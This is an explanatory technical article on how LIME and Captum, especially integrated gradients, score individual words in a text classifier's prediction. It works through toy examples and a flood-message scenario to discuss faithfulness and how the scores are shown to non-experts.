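# LIME and Captum: explaining a text classifier's prediction word by word, and showing the result to non-experts

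## Text classifiers and what a word score claims

LIME and Captum are tools for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. When the model reads text, both can give each word a number showing how much it counted for or against that answer, and most people see these numbers as coloured words or a short bar chart. The models concerned are text classifiers, such as spam filters, which assign each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Other text classification tasks listed in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) include language identification, authorship attribution and sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by whether the writer's attitude is positive or negative.

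Course slides from Wellesley College mention a more urgent use, sorting emergency text messages into classes that responders can act on. Suppose a river floods a town and thousands of people text for help. A classifier sorts their messages into "medical", "rescue" and "information only", and a dispatcher handles them in that order. If the dispatcher finds a message about a trapped neighbour under "information only", they will want to know why the classifier put it there.

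### From text to probabilities

A neural network cannot work on raw text, so software first splits it into tokens, the units the classifier takes as input. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. For example, slides from Stanford University show "Hugging" split into "Hu" and "gging". The same step usually adds tokens that mark the beginning and end of the text.

From the tokens the model computes one raw score for each class, known as a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A last formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes it comes down to

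p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the logit of one class minus the logit of the other. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline* runs a real sentiment classifier on "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life" and gets "positive" with a probability of 0.96. The logits behind that answer are 1.61 for "positive" and −1.56 for "negative", so z is 3.17. In a two-class task the usual rule is to answer yes above 0.5 and no otherwise.

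The formula flattens out towards both ends, so the same change in z moves the probability less when the classifier is already nearly certain. Adding 1 to z lifts a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it lifts 0.982 only to 0.993. A word can therefore change the raw score a good deal and barely change the probability.

Some classifiers' predictions can be explained without a special tool. Jurafsky and Martin classify a film review with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the text by a learned weight and adds up the results. The review has three words from a list of positive words, weighted 2.5 each, and two from a list of negative words, weighted −5 each, so the positive words contribute +7.5 and the negative words −10. Four features with smaller contributions and a constant bring the total to 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 for "positive". The terms of this sum explain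 the prediction because they show how much each feature contributed. A neural network doesn't provide such a list. It combines tokens with one another through many layers, and a word's effect depends on the words around it. Methods like LIME try to construct a list of contributions after the network has made its prediction.

### One prediction and one class at a time

The dispatcher wants a local explanation, which accounts for a single prediction. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) distinguishes this from a global explanation, which describes the trained model independently of any particular prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that a feature can matter to a model overall but not in a given case, or the other way round. If "trapped"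 hardly counted in one message, the dispatcher has learned little about what the classifier does with "trapped" in the next.

Each word or token gets an attribution score, a number with a sign and a size. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation shows "sneeze" and "headache" counting for flu and "no fatigue" counting against it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call words that count for a prediction evidence and words that count against it counter-evidence.

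Every score is for or against a target class, which the person running the method chooses. It need not be the class the classifier predicted. The dispatcher could ask for scores for "information only", where the message went, or for "rescue", where it should have gone. A positive score would mean that the word pushed the message towards the wrong class in the first case and the right class in the second. With two classes, switching the target reverses the signs of scores that measure changes in probability. With three, the signs may not all reverse, because a word can raise the probability of two classes and lower that of the third. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the library's project page, describes a positive score as a contribution to "the final prediction", but in the code beside that sentence the user sets the target by hand.

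### A method and a library

LIME is a single method, published in 2016, though it is often presented alongside Captum as if the two were competing products. It deletes words from a text at random, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The Lime package, which the method's inventors distribute, only needs a function that takes raw text and returns a probability for each class.

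Captum is a library of ready-made code for models built with the PyTorch framework. Facebook's engineers developed it and released it publicly at a PyTorch conference in mid-October 2019, according to Facebook (2021). A paper describing the library, *Captum* (2020), followed the next September. The latest version listed at piwheels' *captum* is 0.9.0, from April 2026. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists fourteen methods that score parts of a model's input, including LIME and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a "no information" input to the real one. Calling a result "the Captum explanation" therefore doesn't identify the method used, which may well have been LIME.

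Neither tool was originally made for the general public. Captum's project page lists model developers and interpretability researchers as its primary audience, and mentions end users only as people to whom an engineer might give a better explanation. The release announcement, *Open-sourcing Captum*, is also written for developers, though Facebook AI wants them to be able to explain their models' results clearly to others.

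Those others are the non-experts. Some of them, like the dispatcher, a doctor, or a moderator who reviews posts a classifier has flagged, know the subject of the text but not machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that a doctor who sees the reasons for a prediction can use medical knowledge to accept or reject it. They also supposed that laymen would be more comfortable with a few weighted words than with a more elaborate model. The rest are people the decision affects, such as the sender of the misfiled message. They know what they meant, but they usually see only one prediction and can't try the classifier on other text.

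### Two words and four probabilities

A classifier small enough to write out in full can show what a word score means. The example here classifies the sentiment of the text "not good", using invented numbers.

| Text the classifier reads | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.2 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 |
| (empty text) | 0.5 |

The classifier gets the text right: 0.2 is well under 0.5, so it answers "negative". The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and see what happens. With "positive" as the target class, a word's score is the probability for the full text minus the probability for the text without that word:

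- "not": 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7
- "good": 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1

Researchers use this method on real models, under names such as erasure and leave-one-out. Captum includes a version called Feature Ablation, which replaces each feature with a stand-in value and calculates the difference in output.

The −0.7 for "not" is unsurprising, but the negative score for "good" is easy to misread. It means only that removing "good" from this text, which leaves "not", raises the probability of "positive" by 0.1. It does not mean that the classifier has misunderstood the phrase or treats "good" as a negative word, since "good" alone gets 0.9 and the empty text gets 0.5. The two scores sum to −0.8, although the probability for the full text is only 0.3 below that for the empty text.

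Adding "good" to the empty text raises the probability by 0.4, but adding it to "not" lowers the probability by 0.1. A single score for "good" cannot represent both effects. Negation also affects human sentiment ratings unevenly. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) analyses ratings in which "never" nearly reverses the score of "good", from 0.556 to −0.542, but raises the score of "better" from 0.486 to 0.666.

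The same thing happens with trained models. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, trained a neural network on Yelp reviews and looked at the phrase "used to be my favorite". In a simple linear model of the same reviews, "favorite" has a strongly positive weight, in the 93rd percentile. But leave-one-out, integrated gradients and two other methods scored it as negative or neutral in that phrase. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure. Their own method scores phrases instead, with "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. They are surely right if the goal is to show how the classifier combined the words in the phrase. But a deletion score measures what would change if the word were missing, and a negative score can be correct for that purpose.

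Changing the target class to "negative" does not help the reader either, because the scores become +0.7 for "not" and +0.1 for "good", and "good" now appears as evidence that the text is negative. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni evidently saw that counter-evidence is awkward to present. When they asked people to judge uncertain predictions in an experiment, they relabelled it as evidence for the other classes to keep the questions simple.

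A minus sign can also mean that a word misled the model. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored words in film reviews by how much erasing them changed the log-likelihood of the correct label, regardless of what the model had predicted. The most negative score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in a review that calls a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. "Skip" got −0.83 in a review urging people to skip work and see the film. Such a list would help a developer looking for errors, but a reader who had learned from it what a minus sign means would misread the scores for "not good", where the word with the minus sign did not mislead the model.

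The toy text exaggerates the effect of deleting a word, because it has only two words and each deletion removes half of it. *Double Trouble* (2021) deleted single tokens from the inputs of three classification tasks and found that accuracy fell by only about 1 to 4 points. In a text of ordinary length, most deletions don't change the predicted label, and the scores describe small changes in a probability.

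### Faithful or merely plausible

A score of −0.1 for "good" looks wrong, but it accurately measures the effect of one deletion. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes these judgements by defining faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be convincing even when the prediction is wrong.

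An implausible explanation may be the most valuable kind, because it can reveal that the classifier has learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had learned to use such words from its training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of the examples containing it were in the atheism class.

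Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. This may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further. They think asking people whether an explanation seems right doesn't protect against this, because people who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

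As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a more exact standard, under which scores are faithful for a given kind of change to the text if they predict, within a set tolerance, how such changes affect the output, and if the model's training included texts changed in that way. The second condition matters in the toy example because the score for "good" depends on the classifier's output for the bare word "not". If the training data included no such fragments, that output may be more or less arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be completely faithful and would rather ask how faithful it is,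 for which model and on which inputs. That question seems sensible for a dispatcher too, who needs scores that are faithful enough for messages like this one.

Several steps separate the classifier's 0.2 from a person's decision to rely on it. Someone picks a target class and a method, and the method computes a score for each word from the classifier's outputs or its internal sensitivities. The scores may change with another run or setting, and even stable scores may not match what the classifier used. Software then displays the scores as colours or bars. The reader interprets these, perhaps wrongly, and accepts or overrules the prediction.

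## How LIME explains one prediction

The earlier scores for "not good" came from deleting one word at a time. LIME instead deletes varying numbers of words, thousands of times, and fits an additive formula to the classifier's outputs. The formula's coefficients are the attribution scores.

The settings described here are the package's defaults for text, taken from a copy of its source code on uithub. They have been stable since June 2020, the date of the latest release listed on piwheels' *lime* page (0.2.0.1). Suppose the flooded town's classifier receives the message "my neighbour is trapped in the attic and the water is rising" and files it under "information only".

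### Deleting words at random

LIME first lists the distinct words in the message. It splits the text at anything other than a letter, digit or underscore, so "can't" would become "can" and "t", and it counts "The" and "the" as different words. The message has twelve words but only ten distinct ones, because "is" and "the" both occur twice. These words need not match the classifier's tokens, since LIME passes each altered message to the classifier as ordinary text and the classifier's own software splits it again.

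To make a perturbed text, LIME draws a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and deletes that many of the distinct words at random. Suppose it draws 3 and picks "is", "attic" and "rising". It deletes every occurrence of each word, which leaves "my neighbour trapped in the and the water". LIME records this text as a row of ten digits, with a 1 for each distinct word that remains and a 0 for each one deleted. It repeats this until it has 5,000 texts, including the original.

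On average, the perturbed texts lack more than half of the distinct words, and about one in ten has no words left. Few of them resemble anything a person would send, which matters for how faithfully the explanation reflects the classifier. Ten distinct words allow only 1,024 combinations, so the 5,000 texts include many duplicates. Thirty distinct words allow more than a billion, and LIME samples very few of them.

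Deleting every occurrence of a word at once makes sense for a classifier that only counts words. The package can also score each occurrence separately, replacing removed words with a placeholder. LIME's API reference recommends this only for classifiers that use word order. But nearly all neural text classifiers do, so the default is arguably the wrong choice for them.

LIME then runs the classifier on all 5,000 texts and records the probability of the target class for each. By default, the target is class 1, which is the second class on the classifier's list because Python counts from 0. If the list is "medical", "rescue", "information only", LIME will explain "rescue" regardless of which class the classifier chose. To show a dispatcher why a message went to "information only", the software must request that class or use the setting that explains the most probable class. LIME can explain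 several classes from the same 5,000 results by fitting a new formula for each.

### Weighting and fitting

A perturbed text that has lost one word tells us more about the original message than one that has lost nine. LIME therefore gives each text a weight:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2v²) )

Here d is the number of distinct words in the original, s is the number deleted, and v is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The expression 1 − √(1 − s/d) is the cosine distance between the text's row of ones and zeros and the original's row of ones. It ranges from 0, when no words are deleted, to 1, when all are. The code multiplies this distance by 100, so the default kernel width there is 25.

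For the ten-word message the weights are as follows.

| Distinct words deleted | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0003 |

Copies that keep at least half of the words carry about 86% of the total weight. Copies missing a single word, the only ones leave-one-out uses, carry about 22%. The weight depends on how many words are missing, not which ones. A copy missing only "trapped" gets the same weight as one missing only "and", although it has lost far more of its meaning.

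Next comes the surrogate model. It predicts the target class's probability by starting from a constant b₀, the intercept, and adding a fixed amount bⱼ for each word that is present. LIME chooses the constant and the amounts that minimise

Σᵢ weightᵢ × (pᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

where pᵢ is the classifier's probability for text i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is in that text and 0 if not. The first part adds up the surrogate's squared errors, weighted so that errors on lightly altered texts cost more. The second part, with λ set to 1, pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero, which makes this a ridge regression. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen words the pull is usually negligible.

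Ribeiro and colleagues originally defined LIME more broadly. The surrogate could be any model simple enough for a person to read, such as a small decision tree, and the best explanation minimised the weighted error plus a penalty for complexity. For text, they used a linear model limited to K words. They left open whether K should vary with the text or with how much the user can take in.

### Choosing the words

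K is 10 by default, so LIME scores every word of the flood message. For a longer text, it selects K words using a method that depends on K. If K is 6 or less, LIME starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. That search becomes slow above 6, so LIME instead fits all the words at once and keeps the K with the largest coefficients, positive or negative. The 2016 paper used a third method, based on Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The package still offers it as an option.

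After choosing the K words, LIME discards the coefficients it used to choose them and fits the surrogate again with only those words. When this second fit leaves a word out, the scores of the K words can include part of its effect, because words tend to be kept together in the perturbed texts. A word's score can therefore change when K changes. If a perturbed text still contains "trapped", it has probably lost few words, so "attic" is more likely to be there too. In a long text, any given word is kept about half the time, and two given words are both kept about a third of the time. If deletions were independent, both would be kept about a quarter of the time.

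### The fit for "not good"

The toy classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.2 for "not good", 0.9 for "good", 0.3 for "not" and 0.5 for the empty text. With two words there are only these four texts, so we can work out the surrogate by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, we weight all four equally and ignore the ridge penalty.

Each word's coefficient is then the average probability of the two texts that contain it minus the average of the two that don't:

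- "not": (0.2 + 0.3)/2 − (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = −0.45
- "good": (0.2 + 0.9)/2 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = +0.15

The intercept is 0.625. Adding up the terms gives the surrogate's own prediction for each text.

| Text | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.175 |
| (empty text) | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The surrogate is off by 0.125 on every line, and no other coefficients give a smaller total squared error. Adding "good" raises the classifier's output by 0.4 on its own but lowers it by 0.1 after "not". An additive formula cannot express negation, where one word changes the effect of another, because it gives each word only one coefficient. For "good", that coefficient is +0.15, the average of the two effects.

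Leave-one-out gave "good" a score of −0.1, while LIME gave it +0.15. Both scores are correct, because the −0.1 applies only to the full text and the +0.15 is an average over texts with and without "not". Readers will probably find it natural to see "good" marked as positive evidence, but in the full text the word lowered the positive score.

According to the package's documentation, users should read a word's score as the amount to subtract from the probability if that word is removed. In its example, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) assigned a newsgroup post to atheism with a probability of 0.57. "Host" and "NNTP", both from the post's header, had scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Subtracting both scores gives 0.31, and the classifier's probability fell to about that when the developers removed the two words. The same arithmetic fails for "not good". Removing "not" should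 raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.65, but the classifier gives 0.9.

### How well the surrogate fits

Along with the scores, LIME returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text and a measure of fit called R². Both let a developer check whether an additive formula was good enough. R² compares the surrogate with the crudest possible alternative, which predicts the weighted average probability for every text:

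R² = 1 − (surrogate's weighted squared error) / (weighted squared error of the constant prediction)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the classifier's answers exactly, and 0 means it does no better than the constant. In the equal-weight example the two errors are 0.0625 and 0.2875, so R² is 0.78. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the fit because a classifier might be too irregular for any linear surrogate, even close to the text in question.

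A high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because LIME calculates it on the same texts it used to fit the surrogate. According to the documentation of ELI5, another Python library for explaining classifiers, the perturbed texts may be too easy to predict, and most may have weights so low that the surrogate describes too small an area to be interesting.

LIME's surrogate can fit the perturbed texts well and still be wrong about the original. This happens with "not good" when LIME runs with its real sampling and weights. Every perturbed text loses at least one word, so the full text appears only once among the 5,000. About half of the others are empty and get almost no weight. The rest are split evenly between "good" and "not", and the surrogate fits those two almost perfectly. The scores are about −0.38 for "not" and +0.22 for "good", with an R² of 0.999. Yet the surrogate predicts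 about 0.52 for "not good" itself, where the classifier gives 0.2.

A two-word text is an extreme case because any deletion removes at least half of it. In a longer message, many perturbed texts stay close to the original, which keeps the surrogate's prediction there close to the classifier's. Even so, comparing the two models' predictions for the original text takes no extra work, and it would have revealed this failure when R² did not.

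### What the mathematics guarantees

For its first few years, LIME had no theory showing that it worked on text, even for simple classifiers. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) provided one for the default procedure, without the step that selects K words. The theory assumes that the classifier takes as input a list of TF-IDF values, which are standard scores based on word counts.

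As the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients provably approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. These values have an exact formula, which becomes fairly intuitive when the kernel width is very large and all perturbed texts count equally. A word then scores high if the classifier's average output for texts containing it is higher than the typical average for texts containing some other word.

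The theorem also states how many samples are enough. For a text with d distinct words the number grows with

d⁹ × e^(10/v²)

and with the precision the user wants. At the default width of 0.25, 10/v² is 160, and e^160 is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover 5,000 samples, or any number a computer could run. That doesn't mean the scores are unreliable at 5,000, because the theorem gives a sufficient number and not the smallest one that would do. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on simple classifiers, the scores came out close to the theoretical values. But the evidence for 5,000 samples comes from such experiments and not from the proof. Nor does the theorem help with choosing the width, for which they know of no principled method, although it can change the scores.

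Another result is that explanations are linear in the model, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, its LIME scores are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Because the flood classifier's three probabilities always add up to 1, linearity also means that a word's scores for the three classes must add up to 0, provided LIME keeps the same words for each class. If "trapped" scored +0.30 for "rescue" and +0.05 for "medical", it would have to score −0.35 for "information only".

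The theory supports LIME most strongly for classifiers that check whether certain words are present. If a classifier returns 1 when a given word appears and 0 otherwise, LIME's score approaches 1 for that word and 0 for all the others. A more complicated classifier returned 1 if a review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words clearly positive scores, with the highest for "food", and gave the other words scores near zero.

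For linear classifiers the result involves TF-IDF itself, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It gives a high value to a word that is frequent in the text but rare in the collection the classifier learned from. A word that appears m times in the text, and in Nⱼ of the collection's N documents, gets

m × (log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1)

and the software then divides all the values by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1. Take a collection of 999 messages in which "trapped" appears in 9 and "the" in all of them. Before the division, a single "trapped" is worth 5.6 and a single "the" is worth 1.

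A linear classifier multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's score for a word is then approximately

1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value

If a word has a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3, its LIME score is about 0.82. This is close to the word's actual contribution of 0.6, so LIME approximately recovers the list of contributions that such a classifier already provides. The scores are about a third too large because deleting some words raises the TF-IDF values of those that remain, and without that rescaling they would match the actual contributions.

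The derivation assumes a very large kernel width, but it matched LIME's output at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words. It applies to the raw linear score, and only roughly to logistic regression, which turns that score into a probability. Neural networks differ even more from the linear case, and Mardaoui and Garreau left more complex models to future work.

### A test with known answers

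When a classifier's workings are visible, researchers can check LIME's answers directly. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, labelled as positive or negative. They trained two kinds of readable classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, and limited each to using at most ten words for any prediction. They therefore knew which words the classifier had used for each test review, and counted how many appeared in LIME's list of ten. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them for both classifiers and both sets of reviews.

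The LIME paper compared LIME with two other methods. The first approximated the whole classifier with a smoother model and measured how sensitive that model was to each word. It found far fewer of the words. The second removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed. It did about as badly as the first on logistic regression and much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. LIME has an advantage there because it deletes words in combination.

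The 90% figure is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in easy conditions. But it measures recall, the share of the true words that LIME found, which doesn't penalize wrong words. If a prediction depended on four words, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. Recall also doesn't measure whether the scores have the right signs and sizes, which are most of what a reader sees. For example, a decision tree can make one word's effect depend on another, as in "not good", and LIME would get full credit for listing both words whatever scores it gave them. Neither kind of classifier tested used word order, so the result may not hold for neural networks that do. The test also used 15,000 samples and tuned settings, so the result may not hold with LIME's defaults.

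Another simulation in the paper did depend on the sizes of the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, used the LIME scores to forecast whether a prediction would change without them, and compared the forecast with the classifier's real behaviour. LIME did better than the three alternatives on all four kinds of classifier, including a random forest that used averaged word vectors, which are much harder to interpret than word counts. This test is closer to what a dispatcher needs, though it checks only whether the predicted label changes.

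### The cost of 5,000 queries

LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier, but it has to run the classifier 5,000 times to explain one prediction. If the town received 2,000 messages, explaining the prediction for each would take ten million runs.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends almost entirely on the classifier. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image classification by Google's Inception neural network took about ten minutes. Users can save time by using fewer samples, but the scores then depend more on chance.

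One way around the problem is to train a second model to predict LIME's scores. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) does this for classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two related language models that are small by current standards. Such a classifier computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and another for the whole text. PLEX passes both vectors through a small neural network and uses the similarity of the results as the word's score. Training adjusts the network so that these similarities match scores from LIME or from SHAP, a related method that also runs the classifier on altered texts.

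The training examples came from 400 sentences per class. For each of four tasks, including fake news detection and recognising signs of depression, it took about an hour to collect the LIME scores and six hours to train the network. After that, a new text needs only one run of the classifier. On short sentences, PLEX took 0.52 seconds on the smallest models, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME and SHAP using only 256 perturbed texts instead of LIME's default 5,000. Rahulamathavan and colleagues also argue that the computation LIME needs grows exponentially with sentence length. That seems wrong for the default procedure, which uses the same number of samples whatever the length, so only the computation per run increases.

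PLEX gives up some accuracy for this speed. The abstract reports more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but the overlap in the most important words is lower. In the emotion classification task, PLEX and LIME ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's own randomness, and comparing two LIME runs would have shown how much. Deleting the top-ranked words lowered the classifier's accuracy by similar amounts for both methods, which suggests that PLEX often picks different words that matter about as much.

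Unlike LIME, PLEX needs the classifier's internal vectors, which a company that only rents access to a model may not have, and it must be retrained for each new classifier. It produces explanations faster than LIME, but because it learns from LIME's scores, it has no built-in way to correct them where they are wrong. For example, LIME's additive scores are a compromise for phrases like "not good", and a network trained on them would learn to reproduce that compromise.

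## What Captum computes for a text

LIME needs only a classifier's outputs. Many of Captum's methods also use the calculations inside the classifier, so they need far fewer runs to explain a prediction. But the developer has to choose a method, and usually also a baseline and an output to explain. Each choice can change the scores the dispatcher sees.

### Gradients or repeated queries

The library's paper, *Captum*, groups most of the methods as gradient-based or perturbation-based. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. If raising the number by 0.001 raises the output by 0.002, the gradient is 2. PyTorch computes the gradients for all input numbers in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. Gradient methods, which include integrated gradients and DeepLift, therefore need access to the network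 itself.

Perturbation methods change the input, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. They include feature ablation, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME. The flooded town can use either kind of method if it runs its own classifier, but it has to use perturbation if it rents one over the internet and receives only probabilities.

The simplest gradient method scores each input by its gradient at the real text, sometimes multiplied by the input's value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, shows how this fails for a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, so the input gets a score of 0 even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Text classifiers have the same problem when they are almost certain,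 because the gradient of the probability can then be close to 0 for every token.

### A path through the embeddings

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by adding up gradients along a path from the baseline to the real text. For an image, the path can start at a black picture and gradually brighten into the photograph. Words, however, have no in-between values. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, but there is no token 5.5, and tokens 5 and 6 may be unrelated words.

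The path therefore runs through the embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, which learns these numbers during training. A small news classifier in one of Captum's tutorials uses 64 numbers per token. Unlike words, embeddings can be mixed in any proportion. Halfway along the path, each token is represented by the average of the baseline's embedding and its own.

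The score for input number i is

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the real text's embeddings, x′ the baseline's, F the output for the target class, and α the position on the path, from 0 to 1. The integral is the average gradient along the path. The score multiplies that average by the distance number i travels. For the one-input network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

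Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at m points:

scoreᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Captum defaults to 50 steps, according to its reference page, *Integrated Gradients*. It uses the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces the points unevenly and weights them so that fewer are needed. LIME runs the model 5,000 times by default. Each step of integrated gradients takes more computation than a plain run because of the backward pass, but the method still takes much less than LIME overall.

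The calculation gives a score for every number in every embedding, so a message of 12 tokens with 64 numbers each has 768 scores. Because that is too many to read, people usually add up the 64 scores for each token. Positive and negative scores can cancel out, so a token with a total near zero may still have affected the network in several ways.

All the scores together add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline:

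Σᵢ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. It holds because, over a very short stretch of the path, the change in the output is the sum of each input's gradient times that input's movement. Adding up all the stretches gives the total change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A token with a score of 0.15 contributes 0.15 to the difference between the two outputs. Leave-one-out scores are not guaranteed to add up to such a total.

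Completeness also lets the developer check the arithmetic. Captum can return a convergence delta, which is the sum of the scores minus the true difference in output. If the delta is far from zero, the developer should use more steps. A delta of zero shows that the software computed the integral accurately, but it is no evidence that the baseline was sensible.

### "Not good" along the path

The toy classifier has an output for each of four texts and nothing in between, so we have to fill in the gaps. Let a be the extent to which "not" is present, from 0 to 1, and b the same for "good". The simplest formula that passes through all four probabilities, known as bilinear interpolation, is

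f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.2a + 0.4b − 0.5ab

For example, "good" alone has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 0.9. The last term represents the negation, because it has an effect only when both words are at least partly present. On the straight path from the empty text, a and b both equal α.

| α | Probability of "positive" | Gradient for "not" | Gradient for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
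| 0.2 | 0.52 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The average gradients over the whole path are −0.45 for "not" and +0.15 for "good". Each word's value changes by 1 along the path, so these averages are also the scores. They add up to −0.30, which is 0.2 − 0.5, as completeness requires.

Near the start of the path, "good" raises the probability, but by the end it lowers it slightly. The leave-one-out scores in the bottom row, −0.7 and −0.1, describe only the full text. Integrated gradients averages over the whole path, and the early increase outweighs the later decrease.

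With five steps, the software would average the last five rows and get −0.5 and +0.1. Their sum is −0.4, so the convergence delta is −0.1, a third of the true difference. Fifty equal steps shrink the delta to −0.01, and Captum's default rule has no error on a formula this simple.

LIME with equal weights also gave −0.45 and +0.15. The two methods agree here because the bilinear formula interpolates simply between the four texts. A neural network can behave quite differently at the points between two texts, which integrated gradients takes into account but LIME never samples.

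### What the axioms settle

Integrated gradients owes much of its reputation to a mathematical argument. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that could show which attribution method was best, but no experiment they considered could distinguish a fault in the method from a fault in the model or an artefact of the altered inputs. They therefore listed properties, called axioms, that any good method should have, and looked for a method that had them all.

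The sensitivity axiom requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient violates this axiom. A second axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that give the same output for every possible input to get the same scores, even if their internal designs differ. DeepLift violates this one because it replaces gradients with larger discrete steps that don't combine correctly from layer to layer.

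Many methods satisfy both axioms, because any path from the baseline to the text gives scores that satisfy them and completeness. In the toy example, a path that brings in "not" completely before starting on "good" gives −0.2 for "not" and −0.1 for "good". The opposite order gives −0.7 for "not" and +0.4 for "good". Both pairs add up to −0.30, but they divide the effect of the negation differently. The straight path divides it equally, taking 0.25 from each word.

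Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight-path method always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Methods that average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms and give different scores. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1. The Shapley method, which averages over every order of introducing the inputs, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

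A later review, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about this line of work. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, which strengthens the case for treating it as the standard path method, but each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also take the baseline as given, which may be the hardest choice to make for text.

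### A different baseline can change a sign

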